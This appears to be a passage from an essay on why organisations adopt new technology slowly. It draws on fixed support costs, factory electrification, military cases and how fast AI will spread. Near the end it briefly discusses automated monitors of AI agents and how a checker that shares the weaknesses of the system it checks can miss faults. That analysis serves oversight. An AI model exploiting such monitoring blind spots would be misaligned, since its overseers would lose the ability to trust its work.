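The device adds more value to an organisation that has the support than to one that lacks it. Suppose the device alone loses $1 million, the support alone loses $2 million, and the two together gain $3 million. A manager who tries each change separately will lose money both times and may conclude that neither is worth making.

Part of the support costs the same however many devices an organisation has. A workshop needs a building and test equipment whether it repairs 100 devices or 1,000. Ignoring interest, adopting the device pays if

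$$n \times t \times g > F$$

where $n$ is the number of units, $t$ the years of use, $g$ the yearly net gain from each unit after its own price and running costs, and $F$ the fixed cost of support. The table takes an invented device that gains $500 a year and needs $2 million of fixed support.

| Plan | Units | Years | Total gain | Result after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet | 100 | 10 | $500,000 | loss of $1.5 million |
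| Large fleet | 1,000 | 10 | $5 million | gain of $3 million |
| One-year trial | 100 | 1 | $50,000 | loss of $1.95 million |
| Large fleet, soon replaced | 1,000 | 3 | $1.5 million | loss of $500,000 |

Over ten years, the gains exceed the costs only if the organisation has more than 400 units. The device is the same in every row, but an official who charges the whole workshop to the trial will report a loss of $19,500 per unit, whereas the large fleet would gain $3,000 per unit. If the official leaves out the workshop to save money, the devices break down and the measured gain falls. If the maker's own mechanics keep the devices running, the trial gives a fair figure for the gain per unit, $g$, but does not show the fixed cost, $F$. A useful trial has to provide the support, measure the gain per unit, and estimate the fixed cost separately for the full fleet. The field trial that Holt's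 commission proposed in 1862 would have done part of this.

Other support costs recur every year. If $f$ is the yearly overhead, the condition becomes

$$n \times g > f + \frac{F}{t}$$

and keeping the device for longer reduces only the last term. With an overhead of $200,000 a year, 100 of the invented devices would earn $50,000 a year and never pay for themselves. The Savannah was in this position, whereas DEC had thousands of orders to pay for its support group.

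The formula fits the air rifle less well. The Austrian plan tied the number of gunsmiths and pumps to the number of rifles, so a larger order would not have made support much cheaper per rifle. The nuclear cruisers are an exception for a different reason. Submarines and carriers already needed the Navy's schools and nuclear yards, so the cruisers added little fixed cost. The Navy gave them up because each ship cost too much for what it contributed.

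Infrastructure may be worth building for a whole country but not for any single organisation in it. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a study of which technologies deserve a government's attention, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that firms and branches of the armed forces invest too little in infrastructure whose benefits others share. If two services in the invented example would each use 300 devices, neither has a reason to build the workshop alone, although their combined use would more than justify it. Small hospitals face this problem when each would have to hire its own analyst to monitor a model.

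### Why factories were slow to electrify

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of complementary investment. Around 1900, electricity drove about 5 percent of the machinery in American factories, and David (1990) found that this share took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor and leaving the shafts in place saved little. Many factories then adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

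David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that with unit drive the walls no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so firms could put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the plant faster, and one department could change its layout without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

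It was reasonable for factory owners to wait before switching to electricity. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old plants that still worked. Suppose a steam mill costs $80,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $50,000 a year to run and $40,000 a year to pay for. If a new steam mill cost about as much to build as an electric one, someone building a new mill would choose electricity. But an owner who has already paid for a steam mill saves $10,000 a year by keeping it.

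In the 1920s the electric share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Manufacturing productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital together, grew by more than 5 percent a year, after three decades of less than 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But electricity had also become cheaper, and hourly wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices over a decade, partly because the United States had closed its borders to mass immigration. David and Wright think these changes reinforced each other, so the surge cannot all be credited to rebuilding the factories.

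The US Army of 1865 resembled the owner of the steam mill because a cheap conversion kept its old muskets useful. The comparison works less well for organisations that had already bought the new device. Emperor Joseph had paid for his air rifles but withdrew them because too many were broken.

### Renting the skills

Staff may need years to learn to run a device that their organisation can buy in a day. The sociologist Paul Attewell calls this burden of learning a knowledge barrier. In *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), he studied how computers spread through American business and found that many firms first obtained computing as a service. For example, a firm could send its employees' hours to a service bureau, which had its own machines and programmers, and receive the pay slips without employing a programmer itself.

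The bureau can spread the cost of its programmers over many customers, and it learns faster than they would. If each customer would encounter a certain fault once in five years, a bureau with 100 customers encounters it 20 times a year. Consultants and simpler machines lower the barrier further. In Attewell's account, adoption then speeds up, and firms begin to do their own computing.

DEC followed roughly this path with its expert system, relying on Carnegie Mellon until its own staff could take over. Service firms can lower the barrier most when their customers have the same problems. Payroll is much alike at every firm, but DEC's rules for configuring its computers were useless to anyone else, so a bureau would have struggled to help the smaller companies that lost their developers.

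Where a technology is used also matters, since a hunter could take a leaking air gun back to its maker but a rifleman on the Danube could not. Lack of knowledge explains little about the rejection of the Spencer rifle, because soldiers learned to use it quickly.

### Adoption capacity and drones

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether countries take up a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how far their armed forces must reorganise to use it. He calls the ability to meet these demands adoption capacity. He predicts that expensive innovations that fit existing routines will favour rich, established powers, cheap ones that disrupt those routines will favour newcomers, and those that are both expensive and disruptive will spread to very few countries.

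Aircraft carriers support the last prediction. They cost a great deal, and navies had to train pilots and deck crews and promote officers who understood aviation, so few countries operated large carrier fleets. Suicide bombing is cheap, but according to Horowitz, older terrorist groups with settled methods were less likely to adopt it than newer ones. The theory is harder to use for forecasting, because it is much easier to judge how flexible an organisation is after it has changed than before.

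Horowitz's theory would probably have underestimated the US Navy's ability to adopt nuclear submarines in 1948. The Navy was old, hierarchical and used to oil, and nuclear submarines required new schools, yards and career paths. The Navy adopted them by letting Rickover build an almost separate organisation inside it. Adoption may therefore depend on whether an old organisation can protect a new one, rather than on how flexible the old one is as a whole.

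Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli applied similar reasoning to drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that even wealthy countries would find drone warfare difficult, because advanced drones require secure communications, trained crews, analysts, maintenance and an industry able to build them. Many commentators had expected drones to spread quickly because they seemed cheap and simple.

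The war in Ukraine supports their account of what drones need, but not their claim that drones must therefore spread slowly. Small drones spread fast, along with the pilots, batteries and spare parts needed to keep them flying. An army fighting for its country's survival can build a support chain in a few years, especially for devices that do not need an airfield, but the United States has had less reason to hurry.

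### How armed forces took up electricity

Horowitz's theory deals with one innovation at a time. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, instead study general-purpose technologies, which have uses across many activities, keep improving, and bring benefits only after other things around them change. Their main case is the electrification of armed forces from the late nineteenth century.

The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 for about half of its battle fleet to have director firing, which let one central post fire a ship's guns together. It began equipping ships with radio in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship. To show that armies were slower, Ding and Dafoe compare naval firing circuits with the electrically powered machine guns that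 the US Army used in Vietnam. The comparison is weak evidence because the machine gun was a different weapon that met a different need.

The people needed to maintain the equipment also came late. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890. The United States did not have one until 1898, when Eugene Griffin, a vice president of General Electric, formed a volunteer corps of about 1,000 electricians and mechanical engineers during the war with Spain. Training sailors was not enough. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of those who became proficient left for civilian jobs.

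Britain created the Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers only in 1942, and the corps had 158,000 members by May 1945. Ding and Dafoe describe it as devoted to electrical equipment, but its name shows that it also did mechanical repairs, so 158,000 overstates the number of electricians.

Delay had causes other than a shortage of electricians. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Ding and Dafoe attribute the delay to senior officers who did not want people on shore giving them orders at sea. Even Fiske, who had spent two decades promoting electricity in the Navy, misjudged radio, writing in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever".

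Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to argue that armed forces depend on civilian industry for general-purpose technologies. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment, and it was good at electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans read Russian messages and captured 100,000 men.

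Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, so Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a check. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad, which suggests that its main weakness was in electricity rather than in new technology in general. The check is imperfect because submarines also used electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for their propulsion.

This theory fits the US Navy's long shortage of engineers and the armed forces' current difficulty hiring people who can maintain AI. It fits the nuclear submarines badly, because Rickover trained operators on a prototype before the first submarine sailed. A reactor has only a few military uses, so one office could plan for all of them. By contrast, nobody in 1890 could have listed everything a navy's electricians would have to repair.

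### A method that needed few new supplies

Morison thought the Navy had judged the Wampanoag partly by its effect on sailors. He also wrote about an innovation that needed hardly any new equipment. In the 1890s a naval gunner set his gun's elevation for the range and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. In 1898 a British captain, Percy Scott, changed the gearing so that a gunner could move the gun fast enough to keep the sights on the target throughout the roll. Scott also mounted the telescope so that the recoil would not drive it into the gunner's eye, and gave his crews a small moving target to practise on.

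William Sims, an American officer who learned continuous-aim firing from Scott, sent report after report to Washington. Officials at first ignored him. Then they answered that American equipment was as good as British, that ships' officers were to blame for any poor training, and that continuous aim was impossible. They had tested it on land and found that men could not move the gun quickly enough. But the men on land had to set a heavy gun moving, whereas at sea the gun's inertia tends to hold it steady while the ship rolls around it, which makes the gunner's work much easier.

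Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice in 1902. In 1899, five American ships had each fired for five minutes at an old hulk about 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in all. Six years later, a single gunner hit a target 15 times in one minute at the same range. Comparing one excellent gunner with a whole squadron is unfair, but that alone cannot explain such a large improvement.

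The Navy already had the guns, shells and crews, so a missing support chain does not explain the resistance. The method needed regular practice, but a navy could organise that with the people it had. Morison thought the officials were defending equipment they had designed, and that officers as a group were defending a familiar way of life. The evidence is consistent with a threat to status. The technical objection failed when somebody checked it, and resistance gave way after the President intervened, although the supplies had hardly changed.

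Status also helps to explain the delay over radio and some of the Wampanoag board's stranger proposals. The pay dispute on the Savannah was openly about rank. Status explains much less about the air rifle, whose patron agreed to withdraw it, or about postwar repeating rifles, since Dyer admired the Spencer but still refused a trial of its successor. Nor does it explain much about the robot mule, since the Marines who found it too loud had no position to protect.

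Morison's case is also famous because the method succeeded. Many other junior officers must have pressed bad ideas on Washington just as persistently, but few historians have written about them.

### Expecting too much of new weapons

Theories of resistance also need to allow for organisations that wrongly embrace a technology. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, describes American weapons whose supporters promised a revolution that never came. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which used magnetic fields instead of an explosive charge, and cancelled it in 2021. The barrel wore out quickly, and ships had too little electricity to fire the gun rapidly. More generators might have solved the power shortage but not the barrel wear.

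The airborne laser, a Boeing 747 meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch, was weakest on doctrine. Former Defense Secretary Robert Gates pointed out that using it would have required a fleet of the aircraft circling inside enemy airspace. The Army spent at least $19 billion on its Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. A later study found that the system's managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

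Lin traces such optimism to several causes. People demand far less evidence for what they want to believe than for what they don't. The American armed forces admire a "can-do" attitude, which makes doubt look like weakness. A programme manager who is frank about problems may lose the budget to a rival service, so official forecasts can be too hopeful even if nobody is fooling themselves.

Small exaggerations compound. If a plan overstates the number of units, the years of use and the gain per unit by 25 percent each, it overstates the total gain by 95 percent. A device expected to gain $3.9 million against $3 million in support costs would then gain only $2 million.

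Officials who know this have good reason to distrust a successful demonstration. Suppose that 10 of every 100 weapons on offer would work in the field, and that a short test passes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. Then 9 good weapons and 27 bad ones pass, so a weapon that passes has only a one in four chance of working. Ripley had to choose among many impractical inventions, which makes his caution easier to understand. Officials who ignored Sims had less excuse, because they could have watched British ships hit their targets repeatedly.

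Lin also cites Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. American troops in the 1991 Gulf War had satellite navigation receivers that weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft now relies on the same system. The law is difficult to test because the short run has no defined length. Lin's examples also cannot show how often optimism is wrong, because he chose them as illustrations.

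He recommends independent technical reviews, spending that rises only as a weapon proves effective, and more small experiments by the units that would use it. By his estimate, less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $384 billion for buying and developing equipment goes to such local work. Small experiments would reveal a robot's noise early, but they are a poorer test of equipment that needs a large workshop, unless somebody lends the unit that support.

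### How fast will AI spread?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the lesson of the electric motor to AI. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve within months, but a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators, and it learns how to do much of this only by using the products. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with the slowest change where mistakes can kill people.

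Ding and Dafoe similarly conclude that AI's main military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s if it takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They acknowledge some evidence that the benefits of general-purpose technologies have been arriving faster.

Electricity took two decades to go from a twentieth of factory power to half. The 2026 figures suggest that AI use has spread much faster. AI tools came to write about 90 percent of the code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and the Pentagon's AI website gained 1.7 million active users within eight months. Office staff already have computers and network connections, so they can start using AI without rebuilding anything.

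The measured results are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The software company's output grew much less than one might expect from AI's share of its code. The gain appeared larger in new code than in old, much as new factories made better use of electric motors than old ones did. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that releases rose far less than coding activity. A company that adds agents without changing its review process is roughly like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its overhead shafts.

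One argument for faster change is that suppliers can provide much of the support remotely, as Attewell's service bureaus did on a smaller scale. The developer employs the engineers and runs the computers, which greatly lowers the fixed cost for a small user, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once. Most hospitals with predictive AI already get models from their record-software supplier, but many don't monitor them, so remote supply has spread the models faster than the practice of checking them.

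Frequent updates can also create work for the customer. If a model saves a hospital $100,000 a year and the hospital spends $20,000 checking each new version on its own patients, the checks use up 20 percent of the saving with one new version a year and 80 percent with four.

AI may also do some of its own maintenance. Automated review already covers most code changes at the software company, and OpenAI uses automated investigators to monitor its agents. AI can help maintain other machines too. Lin describes an Air Force system that monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail. If software can take over most of the checking, small organisations could afford devices that now need a support group like DEC's.

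Automated checks work less well if the checker shares the weaknesses of the system it checks. An independent reviewer that catches 80 percent of faults would miss 20 out of every 100. If neither system can detect half of the faults, the same reviewer would catch 80 percent of the other half, or 40, and miss 60. People also cannot rely on a system's own estimate of its uncertainty. Lin describes an experimental military program for finding missiles that was right only about 25 percent of the time when the viewing angle changed, but gave 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers.

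AI will probably spread fastest where users can see at once whether the result is right, as with a draft email, and more slowly where somebody has to test it locally, as with a model that predicts illness. But organisations can use AI without overseeing it, so a shortage of testers may delay the benefits more than the use. The earliest evidence may come from software, where releases should soon start to catch up with coding if suppliers and automated reviewers can take over most of the checking. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap between the two should last for years, although weak demand for new software could also keep it open.
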